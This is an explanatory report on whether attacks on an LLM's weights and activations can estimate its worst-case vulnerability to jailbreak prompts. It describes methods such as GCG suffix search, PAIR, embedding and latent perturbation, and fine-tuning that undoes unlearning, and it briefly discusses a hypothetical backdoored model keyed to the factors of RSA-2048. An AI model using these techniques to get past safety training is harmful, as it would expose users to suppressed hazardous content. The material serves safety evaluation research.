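# Can attacks on a language model's weights and activations predict its worst-case vulnerability to prompts?

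## What is being predicted, and why can prompt testing not settle it?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text by computing how likely each possible next word is, given the words so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. The models' training text includes a lot of material that developers do not want to pass on to users, such as how to culture a pathogen or break into a network, so developers train the models further to keep it out of their answers. They usually test whether this worked with an *input-space attack*, or prompt attack, which changes only the text given to the model. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past the safeguards.

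Testers can try only some prompts, and the users of a released model will try others. Evaluators want to know how badly the model could behave under the most effective prompt anyone might ever find, but no method measures that directly. In the main study of the question, *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues attack a model's weights and activations and use the results to estimate what unknown prompts could elicit.

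### From text to answer

A language model's tokenizer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a list of 128,000 tokens for Meta's Llama 3 models. In the smallest of these models, each token becomes an embedding, a vector of 4,096 numbers, and the vectors pass through 32 layers. Each layer combines the vectors it receives with its weights, which are numbers fixed in training, to produce new vectors called activations. The model then outputs a probability for each of the 128,000 tokens being the next one. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation.

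The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of these single steps, so the opening words matter a great deal. Once an answer has begun with "Sure, here is", a refusal is unlikely to follow.

An attacker can intervene at several points on this path. A prompt attack chooses only the tokens. An *embedding-space attack* sets the embedding vectors directly instead of choosing tokens. A *latent-space attack* adds numbers to the activations at an inner layer. Pruning deletes weights, and a *fine-tuning attack* retrains them. All of these except the prompt attack are *model tampering attacks*.

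### What the attacks try to undo

Developers suppress unwanted capabilities in two main ways. Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests that it has the knowledge to fulfill. Unlearning aims to remove that knowledge, so that the model would fail even if it did not refuse.

The standard test of unlearning in this field is WMDP-Bio, which asks multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. Random guessing scores 25%, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model scores 70%. Che and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to this model, and the best version from each method scored between 24% and 32%. One method disturbs the model's activations on hazardous text while keeping them stable on ordinary text, and another trains the model to imitate someone who doesn't know the subject.

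A model could score near 25% because it lacks the information or because it still has the information but no longer outputs it. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to suspect the second explanation: fine-tuning rewards or corrects a model's outputs and does not directly shape its internal representations. The paper cites earlier work that likens fine-tuning to a "wrapper" around a stable set of capabilities.

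Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) also provide direct evidence in *Soft Prompt Threats*. They took a Llama 2 model that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books and wrote 55 questions with short answers. Their embedding-space attack pushed the model towards an affirmative opening that gave no hint of the answer, and the model then gave significantly more correct answers than when asked plainly. Since the attack did not contain the answers, the correct ones must have come from the weights or from luck. The scoring left room for luck because one correct response among many attempts counted. They were also surprised to find that sampling many responses to the same question could be a strong attack on its own.

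### How prompt attacks search

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known automated prompt attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG appends a 20-token suffix to a harmful request and searches for the suffix that makes the model most likely to begin its reply affirmatively. Because tokens are discrete, the search cannot adjust them gradually. GCG uses the model's gradients to estimate which replacement tokens would help at each position in the suffix. It draws 512 single-token swaps from that shortlist, runs the model on each, keeps the best, and repeats the process 500 times. With a separate suffix for each request, GCG succeeded against Llama-2-7B-Chat on 56% of harmful requests.

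GCG extends AutoPrompt, an older method that also ranks replacements by gradient. At each step, AutoPrompt fixes one position in advance and tries swaps only there. This small difference affects the results, as AutoPrompt reached only 45% on the same test. The gap widened when one suffix had to work on many requests, with AutoPrompt reaching 35% on new requests and GCG reaching 84%.

BEAST builds its string of tokens by beam search, which extends several candidates at once and keeps the most promising. It guides the search with the probabilities that the model assigns to text, rather than with gradients. In PAIR, a second language model writes an attack in ordinary language, receives a report on how well it did, and writes an improved one. Che and colleagues adapted both methods and added a hand-written prompt that presents the biology quiz as an answer key checked by experts.

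All their attacks are *universal attacks*, meaning that one addition must work across many questions. On a multiple-choice test, an attack tailored to a single question could just push the model towards option C, and the higher score would not be evidence that the model knew the answer. For the same reason, they kept the search from copying the answer options into the attack by placing the BEAST tokens between the question and the options.

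### What counts as success

For an unlearned model, *attack success* is the rise in test accuracy that the attack causes. For a model with refusal training, it is the share of harmful requests that the model answers under attack. A person or program has to decide which answers count as harmful, and that judgment is less settled than it appears when results are reported as exact percentages.

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran eight automated judges over the same 1,040 responses to GCG, half from a Llama 2 model and half from a Llama 3 model. The measured success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the judge, while a human annotator put it at 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. One judge flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. The study also tested a tampering attack that removes a single direction tied to refusing from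 the activations. Every judge gave this attack a success rate 58 to 91 percentage points higher than GCG's. The judging may therefore account for a gap of a few points between two attacks, but probably not for a gap of 58.

### Why a prompt test gives only a lower bound

Write h(f, x) for the harm that prompt x elicits from model f, for instance the probability of a harmful answer, and X for the set of all prompts the model can accept. *Worst-case input-space vulnerability* is then

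V(f) = the maximum of h(f, x) over every x in X.

For a universal attack, x is the shared addition and h is its success rate over the whole set of questions. The definition takes a maximum, so the behaviour of typical prompts does not matter. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines vulnerability similarly, as the probability of undesirable behaviour under the worst change to the input within a given budget.

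A tester tries a finite set S of prompts and reports the worst result. Since S is a subset of X, the maximum over S cannot exceed the maximum over X, but the test gives no bound on the gap between them. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes demonstrated capabilities as a lower bound on what a system can do. A successful attack gives such a bound, but a failed attack does not rule out that other prompts would succeed.

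A tester can try only a tiny fraction of X. Even for a short prompt of 20 tokens, a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows 128,000^20 strings, or about 1.4 × 10^102. Che and colleagues point out that such strings vastly outnumber the particles in the known universe. One GCG run at the settings above evaluates 500 × 512 = 256,000 candidates, or about one in every 5 × 10^96 of these strings.

A huge space of possible prompts need not contain a bad one. If similar prompts always got similar responses, a modest sample could stand in for the rest. But *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that small changes in wording can shift behaviour unpredictably. Its attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences it tested, although the original evaluations of most of the 12 had found success rates near zero. If only one prompt in 10^30 works,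 a random sample of any feasible size will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker with a good search method might still find it.

The search method matters even for a single named attack. GCG's success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat was 56% in the original study and 4.2% in a study by Wan and colleagues. Wan and colleagues used eight judges, including the original study's refusal-phrase matching, and none gave GCG a rate above 7.7%. Most of the difference must therefore come from how each team chose its requests and ran the search. Both figures are valid lower bounds on the model's vulnerability to prompts, but a tester with only the lower one could not have known how much it understated that vulnerability.

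*Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* (Gal, 2024) illustrates the problem with an imaginary cooking assistant that is asked how to take fries out of hot oil and how to take a cake out of the oven. Asked plainly, the assistant gives safe advice on both. When the prompt adds "I have no utensils", it recommends using fingers for the fries, and measured risk rises from 0 to 0.5. When the prompt also rules out gloves, measured risk reaches 1.0. The assistant is the same in all three tests, so the increase comes only from the tester trying harder.

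Prompt testing cannot settle the question even for the most heavily defended models. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports several hundred thousand test prompts against four leading models. It defines a universal jailbreak as an attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The testers found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but they add that this is "not a certificate of safety". According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release. Anthropic rates the bypass as minor and knew of no universal jailbreak three weeks after launch, but it considers full robustness "probably impossible" for any model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, compares two models released six months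 apart and finds that one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other. The institute still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

### Attacking the inside of the model

Tampering attacks avoid the search through tokens. In an embedding-space attack, as Schwinn and colleagues describe it, the attacker freezes the weights, appends some free vectors e to the embedded request, and repeats one small update:

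e ← e − α · sign(∇L).

Here L measures how far the model's output is from a target such as "Sure, here is", the gradient ∇L gives the direction in which L grows fastest, and α sets the step size. Each step moves all the vectors at once, by amounts as small as the attacker chooses. The resulting vectors may not match any real tokens, in which case no user could type them.

A latent-space attack runs the same kind of optimisation deeper in the network. Che and colleagues perturb the activations at layer 5 and cap the size of the perturbation, as they do for embeddings.

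Pruning is cruder. The procedure used, WandA, scores each weight from its value and the inputs that reach it, then deletes the lowest-scoring 15%. It has no harmful target, so any hazardous knowledge that comes back is a side effect of the deletions.

Fine-tuning attacks briefly continue the model's training. Some update every weight, while others use LoRA, which trains small added modules and leaves the original weights unchanged. Against unlearned models, the study's runs lasted 1 to 50 steps and used 64 to 400 passages of text. The passages came from hazardous biology papers in some runs, harmless biology papers in others, and Wikipedia articles in a "benign" version. Against models with refusal training, most runs used a few dozen examples of compliance with harmful requests.

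### Two reasons to tamper

One reason to run such attacks is that real attackers can run them too. Anyone can download and retrain an open-weight model, thieves may leak a closed one, and some companies let customers fine-tune models through an online service. *TamperBench* (2026), a suite of tampering attacks and defences, addresses this danger for open-weight models. In that setting, a successful tampering attack is itself the harm under study.

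The other reason is to learn about a model's vulnerability to prompts, and this report considers only that reason. Casper and colleagues say explicitly that their latent-space attacks are meant to address failures that developers did not foresee, not attackers with access to the activations. The same reasoning applies to closed models. Their users can only enter prompts, but the developer can tamper with the weights before release or let an outside evaluator do so. A high tampering score for a closed model does no harm in itself. Its value is as evidence about the model's vulnerability to prompts, and that value depends on how the two are related.

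### Three claims about the relation

Let T(f) be the success of some tampering attack on model f. T is a *strict upper bound* if logic guarantees that T(f) is at least V(f) for every model. Experiments cannot confirm this because nobody observes V(f), but a single prompt attack that is more successful than the tampering attack would refute it.

A *conservative estimate* is weaker. It means that T(f) has usually exceeded the success of the prompt attacks researchers have measured, but there is no guarantee that it will for the next attack. To test it fairly, researchers need a *held-out attack*, which played no part in building the defence or the predictor and stands in for attacks that do not exist yet.

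*Correlation* means that prompts succeed more on the models where tampering succeeds more. An estimate can be conservative without being correlated. If fine-tuning restored 40 points of accuracy in every model of a group, it might recover more than any known prompt attack but would not show which models are most vulnerable to prompts. Conversely, an attack that always recovered exactly half of what prompts recover would rank the models perfectly but understate how vulnerable each one is.

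## Why would tampering give an upper bound at all?

The argument for an upper bound grew out of adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and then train the model to behave well on them. This only fixes the failures that somebody finds. Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) discusses an example, from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, of a failure that the search would almost certainly miss. In the example, a model behaves well unless its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a very large number whose factors nobody has published. Developers would have to factor the number themselves to see the bad behaviour in a test. If someone published the factors years later, an ordinary prompt could include them and make the model misbehave.

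### Pseudo-inputs

Christiano suggested making the search easier by only requiring the searcher to describe an input, not produce one. He calls this description a *pseudo-input*. For example, the searcher can write "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" without factoring the number. A judge who understands the model's workings then decides whether the model would misbehave on inputs that fit the description.

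Mathematicians call this a *relaxation*, which replaces a hard search over one set with an easier search over a larger set that contains the first. The descriptions cover every real input, since each one has a description, but they also cover many inputs that nobody can produce.

Hubinger quotes two conditions that Christiano set for a useful relaxation. It must still be fairly easy for a model to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input, and easy for the searcher to find a bad pseudo-input if there is one. The first condition allows descriptions such as "an input that contains X" but excludes "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", because the latter assumes the misbehaviour it is supposed to reveal, so no model could pass.

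A rule that separates fair descriptions from unfair ones is hard to write, so Hubinger proposed a weighting instead. The penalty for a pseudo-input α is roughly

P(a real input fits α) × P(the model misbehaves, given that the input fits α).

A far-fetched description then counts for little, even if the model would certainly misbehave on it. Current tampering attacks have no such weighting, so a perturbation counts in full no matter how unlikely it is that any prompt would have the same effect.

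### From descriptions to activations

Hubinger's scheme needs a judge that can reason about a model's behaviour on inputs that nobody has seen, and no such judge existed in 2019. Adam Jermyn's *Latent Adversarial Training* (2022) proposed a version that developers could run on an ordinary neural network. Instead of writing a description, Jermyn's adversary, called the Surgeon, edits the model's activations, for instance by adding 5 to one neuron. If the RSA-2048 model has an internal switch that flips when the factors appear, the Surgeon needs to find only the switch, not the factors.

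Casper and colleagues put this into practice two years later. They searched for harmful perturbations at a single hidden layer and trained models to withstand them, which usually also made the models more robust to other kinds of attack. They point out that the mapping from one layer to the next is typically not *surjective*, so some activation patterns never arise from any real input. The same conclusion follows from counting, because there are finitely many prompts up to any fixed length and they can produce only finitely many activation patterns, while an attacker who adds arbitrary numbers to the activations can choose from a continuum.

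Casper and colleagues regard the extra patterns as an advantage. Inner layers represent concepts in a more compressed and structured form than text does, so a failure that is hard to trigger with words may be easier to trigger by changing activations. But because of these extra patterns, successful tampering doesn't prove that any prompt would succeed.

All this work aimed to train safer models. Che and colleagues instead use the attacks to measure models, so it matters how a tampering score relates to V(f), the worst-case vulnerability to prompts.

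### The inequality and its gap

Let P be the set of changes that a tampering attack may make to a model f, and let h(f, p) be the harm that results from change p. The best possible attack of this type has success

T\*(f) = the maximum of h(f, p) over every p in P.

Now suppose that for every prompt x, P contains some change that makes the model behave exactly as it would on x. This condition is called *inclusion*. If it holds, P offers the attacker every outcome that prompts offer and perhaps more. A maximum cannot fall when options are added, so

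V(f) ≤ T\*(f).

The proof uses no facts about neural networks, and no experiment could overturn it. Unfortunately, nobody can measure T\*(f) either. An evaluator runs a search through P and records T(f), the harm from the worst change that the search happened to find. Since that change is one of the options in P,

T(f) ≤ T\*(f).

V(f) and T(f) are therefore both at most T\*(f), but either could be the larger of the two. If T\*(f) is 0.9, then T(f) could be 0.3 and V(f) 0.6, or the reverse. So a tampering test can underestimate V(f), just as a prompt test can.

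The weakness is most serious when T(f) is low. A low T\*(f) would limit V(f), but a low T(f) doesn't show that T\*(f) is low, because a poor search also produces a low T(f). When T(f) is high, T\*(f) must be high too, so the upper bound on V(f) rules out very little.

Relaxations give real bounds in other fields because people can solve the relaxed problem exactly. A planner who must assign whole trucks to routes can pretend that trucks come in fractions, solve that easier problem exactly, and know that no real plan does better. No comparable method exists for attacks on large language models. Gradient steps lead to a good perturbation, but with no guarantee that it is the best one.

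It is still reasonable to hope that a tampering search gets closer to its own maximum than a prompt search does, because a continuous search can adjust every coordinate at once, while GCG has to test one token swap after another. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) estimate that one ten-step attack in their continuous training method uses about 128 times less computation than one attack in an earlier method based on GCG. This is strong evidence that a continuous search needs little computation, but the search can still stop well short of the maximum.

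The inequality also requires h to mean the same thing on both sides. Attacks often maximise the probability of an opening such as "Sure, here is", while a judge scores the whole answer, so even a perfect search for the opening could miss the most harmful answer. A universal tampering attack, which uses one perturbation for every question, can only bound universal prompt attacks. If real attackers write a new prompt for each question, they have an option that P lacks.

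### A model with three tokens

A toy example shows how the size of P matters. A model has a vocabulary of three tokens, with one-dimensional embeddings at 0, 1 and 4, and its prompts are one token long. The tester starts from the token at 0 and may add any number from −ε to ε. Harm is 1 if the result is above some threshold and 0 otherwise.

Suppose harm begins above 3. The token at 4 is then a working jailbreak, so V = 1. With ε = 1, the tester can reach every value from −1 to 1, which includes the token at 1 but not the token at 4. Even a perfect search therefore finds nothing harmful, so T\* is 0, which is below V and not an upper bound on it.

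Now suppose harm begins above 4.5. None of the three tokens lies that high, so no prompt can cause harm and V = 0. But with ε = 5, the tester can reach 4.6, which is harmful, so T\* = 1 and the test raises a false alarm.

A larger ε prevents the first error but makes the second more likely. In this example, any limit from 4 to 4.5 gives the right answer for both thresholds. However, the tester could only choose such a limit deliberately by already knowing where harm begins, which would make the test unnecessary. Real embeddings have thousands of dimensions, and a region wide enough to include every token also includes an enormous number of vectors that don't correspond to any token.

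The search can fail even with a suitable limit. If harm begins above 3 and ε is 5, inclusion holds and T\* = V = 1. But harm is 0 at and around the starting point, so a gradient search has no slope to follow and returns T = 0. Real attacks avoid this by maximizing a smoother quantity, such as the probability that the reply opens affirmatively. This works if that quantity rises toward the harmful region.

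### Which attacks contain the prompts?

#### Free embeddings

Embedding-space attacks come closest to satisfying inclusion. Every string of 20 tokens corresponds to a sequence of 20 embedding vectors, so an attacker who can set 20 vectors to any values can reproduce the effect of any 20-token string. Schwinn and colleagues place no limit on the size of their perturbations because they want to see the model's worst-case output.

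The guarantee covers only strings of the same length in the same position. Twenty free vectors appended to a request can reproduce any 20-token suffix, but not a 300-token role-play or a rewording of the request itself. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) distinguishes attacks that append new vectors, as Schwinn and colleagues do, from attacks that modify the vectors of the existing prompt. Freely modifying the existing vectors can reproduce any rewording of the same length, but not an added suffix. A bound on all prompts would therefore need free vectors at every position the model can accept.

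*Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models* (2023) uses the same relaxation, but to find prompts. It searches the continuous embedding space, then converts each candidate back into tokens and scores the resulting text, because it assumes an attacker who can only enter text. It is therefore still a prompt attack, and its successes give lower bounds on V(f). To get an upper bound, a tester has to skip the conversion and allow vectors that no prompt could produce.

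Many successful vectors stop working when they are converted to real tokens. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) optimises a single embedding that leaves a reasoning model stuck, then tries to replace it with real tokens. The replacement usually fails because the nearest tokens are further from the embedding than the attack can tolerate. This resembles the false alarm in the three-token model, but the match is imperfect because the result only shows that tokens close to one successful vector fail, and tokens elsewhere might work.

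#### Embeddings with a size limit

Inclusion can fail completely if the size of the perturbation is limited. Xhonneux and colleagues define a discrete set of attacks, which consists of all suffixes of m tokens, and a continuous set, in which the attacker may move the embedding of each existing prompt token by a distance of at most ε. They set ε between 0.05 and 0.1 times the average size of a token embedding, depending on the model.

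Even under the larger limit of 0.1, two embeddings of average length are close enough only if their directions differ by less than 6 degrees. Embeddings at right angles are about 1.4 apart, 14 times that limit. Unless the vocabulary contains near-duplicates, the only real prompt in the continuous set is the one the attacker started from. The set also excludes prompts with an added suffix, because every input in it has the same number of positions as the original prompt.

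Even so, Xhonneux and colleagues found that training models against these tiny perturbations made them substantially more robust to GCG and other prompt attacks. Inclusion cannot explain this result, so it must come from how these models represent text. Perhaps small perturbations and adversarial prompts exploit some of the same weaknesses. Any such explanation has to be tested on each model, because it might hold for only some of them.

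The capped embedding attack of Che and colleagues cannot cover even all prompts of the same length unless its cap is at least as large as the distance between the embeddings of any two tokens an attacker might swap.

#### Activations at one layer

A latent-space attack with no size limit seems able to reproduce the effect of any prompt of a given length. The upper layers of the model work only on the output of the lower layers. An attacker who can set every activation at layer 5 to any value can therefore choose the exact values that another prompt of the same length would have produced.

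The argument holds for the first word of the answer but can fail for later words. When the model computes each later word, each layer uses the vectors it received for the earlier words. Layers 1 to 5 therefore still use vectors from the original prompt, because the attacker changed only the output of layer 5. To imitate a different prompt throughout the answer, the attacker would also have to adjust the activations for each new word. An attack that perturbs only the prompt's positions, or only a prefix of the prompt, may be unable to do this.

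Size limits cause the same trouble here as they do for embeddings. A reader of Jermyn's post described a neuron that stays close to zero until the factors of RSA-2048 appear and then becomes very large. If the Surgeon may make only small edits, it cannot activate this neuron directly. It would have to find many small edits to the neurons that feed into it, which might be as hard as factoring the number. The reader suggested a budget that would allow either a few large edits or many small ones. Even with a more generous budget, the Surgeon would fail to trigger some cryptographic backdoors.

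Casper and colleagues also clip the perturbed activations to the range that occurs naturally in the current batch of examples, to keep the attack out of irrelevant parts of activation space. Clipping probably reduces false alarms, but it also excludes any prompt that would push a neuron outside that range, as an unusual adversarial prompt might.

#### Pruning and fine-tuning

Pruning involves no search, so P contains only the pruned model. We have no reason to expect that model to behave as badly as the original would under its worst prompt.

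A short fine-tuning run isn't logically guaranteed to give an upper bound on what prompts can do. Each combination of data, learning rate and number of steps produces one new set of weights, so an evaluator who tries several combinations gets only several fine-tuned versions. To cover every prompt attack, at least one of these versions would have to match the original model's response for each possible prompt, and a handful of versions can't do that. Suppose that a model gives out hazardous information only after a secret password. Sixteen steps of training on biology papers might bring the information out, or might leave the password mechanism untouched.

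Unlimited fine-tuning has the opposite problem. Given enough data and steps, an attacker can teach a model hazardous material it never knew, so T\*(f) reaches its maximum for almost any model. V(f) ≤ T\*(f) is then true but useless, because almost every model gets the same upper bound. Jermyn noticed the same problem with the Surgeon. If developers want a model never to output the word "kill", the Surgeon can always make it do so by pushing the final layer's activations towards that word.

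Jermyn's remedies were to keep the Surgeon away from the last few layers, to let it change perhaps 10% of the activations in a layer, and to limit the size of each change. These restrictions help meet Christiano's first condition, that a model must have some chance of passing. But each one also shrinks P, which makes P less likely to contain every prompt. A test that a good model can pass may therefore lose the guarantee that made the relaxation attractive.

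None of the six tampering attacks studied by Che and colleagues gives a strict upper bound. Pruning and short fine-tuning do not satisfy inclusion. For the embedding and latent attacks, inclusion depends on the caps and the positions perturbed, and the measured score could be lower than T\*(f) whether or not inclusion holds. Che and colleagues do not claim a strict bound. Based on their experiments, they call fine-tuning a conservative estimate.

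### Testing beyond the expected load

Che and colleagues motivate their method with the safety-engineering principle that engineers should test a critical system under stresses at least as extreme as those it will meet in use, citing *Generalizing the safety factor approach* by Clausen, Hansson and Nilsson (2006). Stephen Casper's talk *Powering Up Capability Evaluations* gives the example of a building designed, and ideally tested, to hold five times its maximum expected load. Small changes to a model's activations or weights would correspond to the extra load.

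The principle works for buildings because load has a scale. A floor that holds five tonnes will also hold one tonne placed in the same way. The corresponding inference for a model is that if it survives tampering, it will also survive prompts. That inference needs either inclusion or experience with many models. There is no common unit in which a perturbation at layer 5 is "five times" as severe as a jailbreak, and nobody knows the expected load, since V(f) is what the test is supposed to help estimate.

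When a floor holds five tonnes of sandbags, engineers also know how much load it withstood. An evaluator has to search for a tampering attack, and when the search fails, the evaluator cannot tell whether the model withstood a severe attack or never faced one.

Che and colleagues acknowledge that tampering and prompt attacks may work through different mechanisms. A model could then be robust to one and weak against the other, just as a floor that holds a load of sandbags may still give way when an earthquake pushes it sideways.

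If a floor collapses under five tonnes, its safety factor is below five, but it may still safely hold the one tonne it will carry. Similarly, a model that outputs hazardous knowledge after a few steps of fine-tuning might still not output it in response to any prompt.

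## Do tampering attacks succeed at least as often as prompt attacks?

A measured tampering score won't necessarily exceed what prompts can do, so researchers have to compare the two on real models. Che and colleagues ran 11 attacks, including five prompt attacks, on more than 70 models. When a model had a suppressed capability that an attack could recover, fine-tuning nearly always did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks. Fine-tuning did slightly worse in a comparison with an attack that most of the team had never seen, and it did not reliably match an attack that spans a whole conversation.

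### How the comparison worked

Every model in the study is a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the smallest Llama 3 chat model. Each of the eight unlearning methods used 1,600 passages of hazardous biology text to remove knowledge and up to 1,600 Wikipedia passages to preserve general ability. The team saved eight evenly spaced checkpoints (copies of the weights) from each training run, and tuned the training so that unlearning progressed gradually from one checkpoint to the next. The 65 models are these 64 checkpoints and one model published by the inventors of the TAR method.

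For the refusal experiments, the team used nine models published by other developers. Eight, including Meta's original, were trained to refuse harmful requests. One of these eight was meant to refuse even when its reply had already begun harmfully, and another to produce incoherent text instead of a harmful answer. The ninth model, Llama-3-8B-Lexi-Uncensored, was trained to comply with every request. StrongReject, an automated grader, scored how fully each model complied.

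The five prompt attacks were GCG, AutoPrompt, BEAST, PAIR and the hand-written "answer key" prompt. The six tampering attacks were embedding perturbation, latent perturbation, pruning, LoRA fine-tuning, full-parameter fine-tuning and benign LoRA fine-tuning. The team also tried translating requests into other languages and filling the prompt with worked examples, but dropped both because they consistently failed.

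All 11 attacks were universal. In the unlearning experiments, every attack except fine-tuning used 64 biology questions from the same test that later measured success. The fine-tuning attacks trained on plain text that contained no quiz questions. The prompt attacks had an advantage over the fine-tuning attacks because they could adapt to the test's format.

In other respects the comparison may have favoured tampering. The GCG attacks used 10 to 50 gradient computations and ran the model 5,120 to 25,600 times, which matches 10 to 50 steps with 512 candidates each. GCG's inventors used 500 steps. For GCG and AutoPrompt, Che and colleagues also generally report the average over several versions of the attack, including strings found on one model and reused on another, whereas a worst-case test would report the most successful version. Searching for longer and reporting the best version might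 both have raised the prompt attacks' scores, though it is unclear by how much. However, even these short GCG searches ran the model at least a hundred times as often as any of the fine-tuning attacks did.

Che and colleagues treat the five prompt attacks as held-out because none of the defences had been trained against them. But the five are well known, and the same team chose both the tampering attacks and the prompt attacks. For a more independent test, co-authors at the UK AI Security Institute supplied a sixth prompt attack and kept it secret from the rest of the team.

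### Accuracy before and after the attacks

Unlearning can lower a model's score on hazardous questions simply by damaging the model. Che and colleagues therefore rate each checkpoint with an *unlearning score*:

(drop in WMDP-Bio accuracy − drop in general ability) ÷ (original WMDP-Bio accuracy − 25%).

General ability is a weighted average of three tests. MMLU and AGIEval, which are multiple-choice, count for a quarter each, and MT-Bench, which grades longer written answers, counts for half. A score of 1 means that the model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions (WMDP-Bio) has fallen to chance with no loss of general ability, and the original model scores 0. Representation rerouting, for example, lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy by 44 points and general ability by 1 point. A 45-point drop would have brought accuracy to chance, so the score is (44 − 1) ÷ 45, or 0.96.

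The table shows the checkpoint with the highest unlearning score for each method. The last three columns give accuracy on WMDP-Bio.

| Method | What the training does | Unlearning score | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | No unlearning | 0.00 | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| GradDiff | Makes the model worse at predicting hazardous text but not ordinary text | 0.17 | 25% | 27% | 67% |
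| RMU | Disturbs activations on hazardous text | 0.84 | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RMU + LAT | Adds latent-space attacks to RMU training | 0.73 | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| RepNoise | Pushes activations on hazardous text towards random noise | 0.78 | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| ELM | Imitates someone who doesn't know the subject | 0.95 | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting (RR) | Turns activations on hazardous text in an unrelated direction | 0.96 | 26% | 28% | 66% |
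| TAR | Rehearses short fine-tuning attacks during training | 0.09 | 28% | 29% | 36% |
| PB&J | Removes directions in the activations that hazardous text depends on | 0.85 | 31% | 32% | 64% |

Across the eight unlearned models, the best tampering attack raised accuracy by an average of 34 points, compared with 4.5 for the best prompt attack. Tampering raised accuracy by at least 23 points more than prompting did for every unlearning method except TAR, whose models resisted fine-tuning but often wrote text that wasn't fluent.

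The best of the five prompt attacks raised the accuracy of the model trained with representation rerouting by only 2 points, while tampering raised it by 40, almost back to the level of the original model. Testing with prompt attacks alone would have made representation rerouting look excellent. A future prompt attack could recover nearly 20 times as much accuracy as the best of the five without exceeding the tampering result.

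These large margins also reflect how little the prompt attacks achieved. They recovered 1 point from three of the models, which could easily be noise, and 2 points from two others. That tampering beat such weak attacks is only weak evidence that it would beat the best possible prompt. Stronger prompt attacks might break these unlearned models too, as they broke most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested.

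The high tampering scores at least show that most of the methods left the knowledge in place. In one fine-tuning attack, the team trained each model for a single step on 64 passages from harmless biology papers, which raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. One step on harmless text is too little to teach a model hazardous biology, so the knowledge must already have been in the weights.

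Che and colleagues write that all their fine-tuning attacks on unlearned models finished within 16 steps, but their table of settings lists one run of 25 steps and three of 50, out of nine. The 25 also looks wrong, because going through 400 passages twice in batches of 16 takes 50 steps. An earlier workshop paper by Che, Casper and colleagues, *Model Manipulation Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Unlearning*, gives the limit as 50 steps of LoRA fine-tuning. The single-step result shows that unlearning is easy to undo whichever limit is correct. But evaluators who want to repeat the test need to know the limit, because 50 steps of training on hazardous papers is a considerably heavier attack than 16.

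### How often fine-tuning came out ahead

The table covers only one checkpoint per method. Che and colleagues also compared the attacks on all 65 models. For each model, they compared the higher of two fine-tuning results, one from LoRA and one from full-parameter training, with the highest of the five prompt results. Fine-tuning did as well or better on 64 models.

In Che and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning attacks usually overestimated a model's vulnerability to the prompt attacks, which makes the estimate cautious. In their list of contributions, they reverse this result and write that fine-tuning attacks can "conservatively over-estimate a model's robustness", a phrase that remains in the final version. An estimate that overstated robustness would be dangerous, since it would make a vulnerable model look safe.

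Fine-tuning did at least as well as the secret attack from the UK AI Security Institute on 60 of the 65 models. This is a worse result than in the first comparison, where fine-tuning fell short on only one model even though it was compared with the best of five prompt attacks. Fine-tuning did at least as well as all six prompt attacks on either 59 or 60 models, depending on whether the exception in the first comparison is also one of the five in the second.

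Evaluators mostly want to know about attacks they haven't seen, and the secret attack is closer to that situation than the five public ones. One attack isn't enough to estimate how often unfamiliar attacks would do better than fine-tuning, but its result suggests that 64 out of 65 is too optimistic to expect in practice.

The refusal experiments gave a similar result with far fewer models. Fine-tuning succeeded more often than the best of the five prompt attacks on all of the nine models except the uncensored one.

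### Where prompts did better

#### Models with nothing to recover

Prompt attacks were more effective than tampering attacks on the original model, which is not one of the 65 because it had not undergone unlearning. Prompts raised its WMDP-Bio accuracy from 70% to 75%, whereas the best of the six tampering attacks reached 71%. The tampering score is therefore not a strict upper bound, even in the study that most strongly supports using it as a conservative estimate.

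This is plausibly because fine-tuning attacks work by undoing suppression, and nobody had suppressed this model's knowledge of biology. A few steps of training on biology papers therefore had little to restore. A well-chosen prompt could still help the model use what it knew, perhaps by making the quiz look like a reliable answer key.

The same explanation fits the uncensored model. Its developer had already trained it to comply with harmful requests, so further training on examples of compliance could do little to make it more compliant. Che and colleagues point out that, unlike the other eight models, it was not designed to resist jailbreaks.

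Meta's original model, which has refusal training but no unlearning, appears in both sets of experiments. Fine-tuning did better than the prompts in the refusal experiments, where it had refusal training to undo, but worse in the biology experiments, where there was no unlearning to undo. The weights were the same, so the difference must come from the task and how the attacks approached it.

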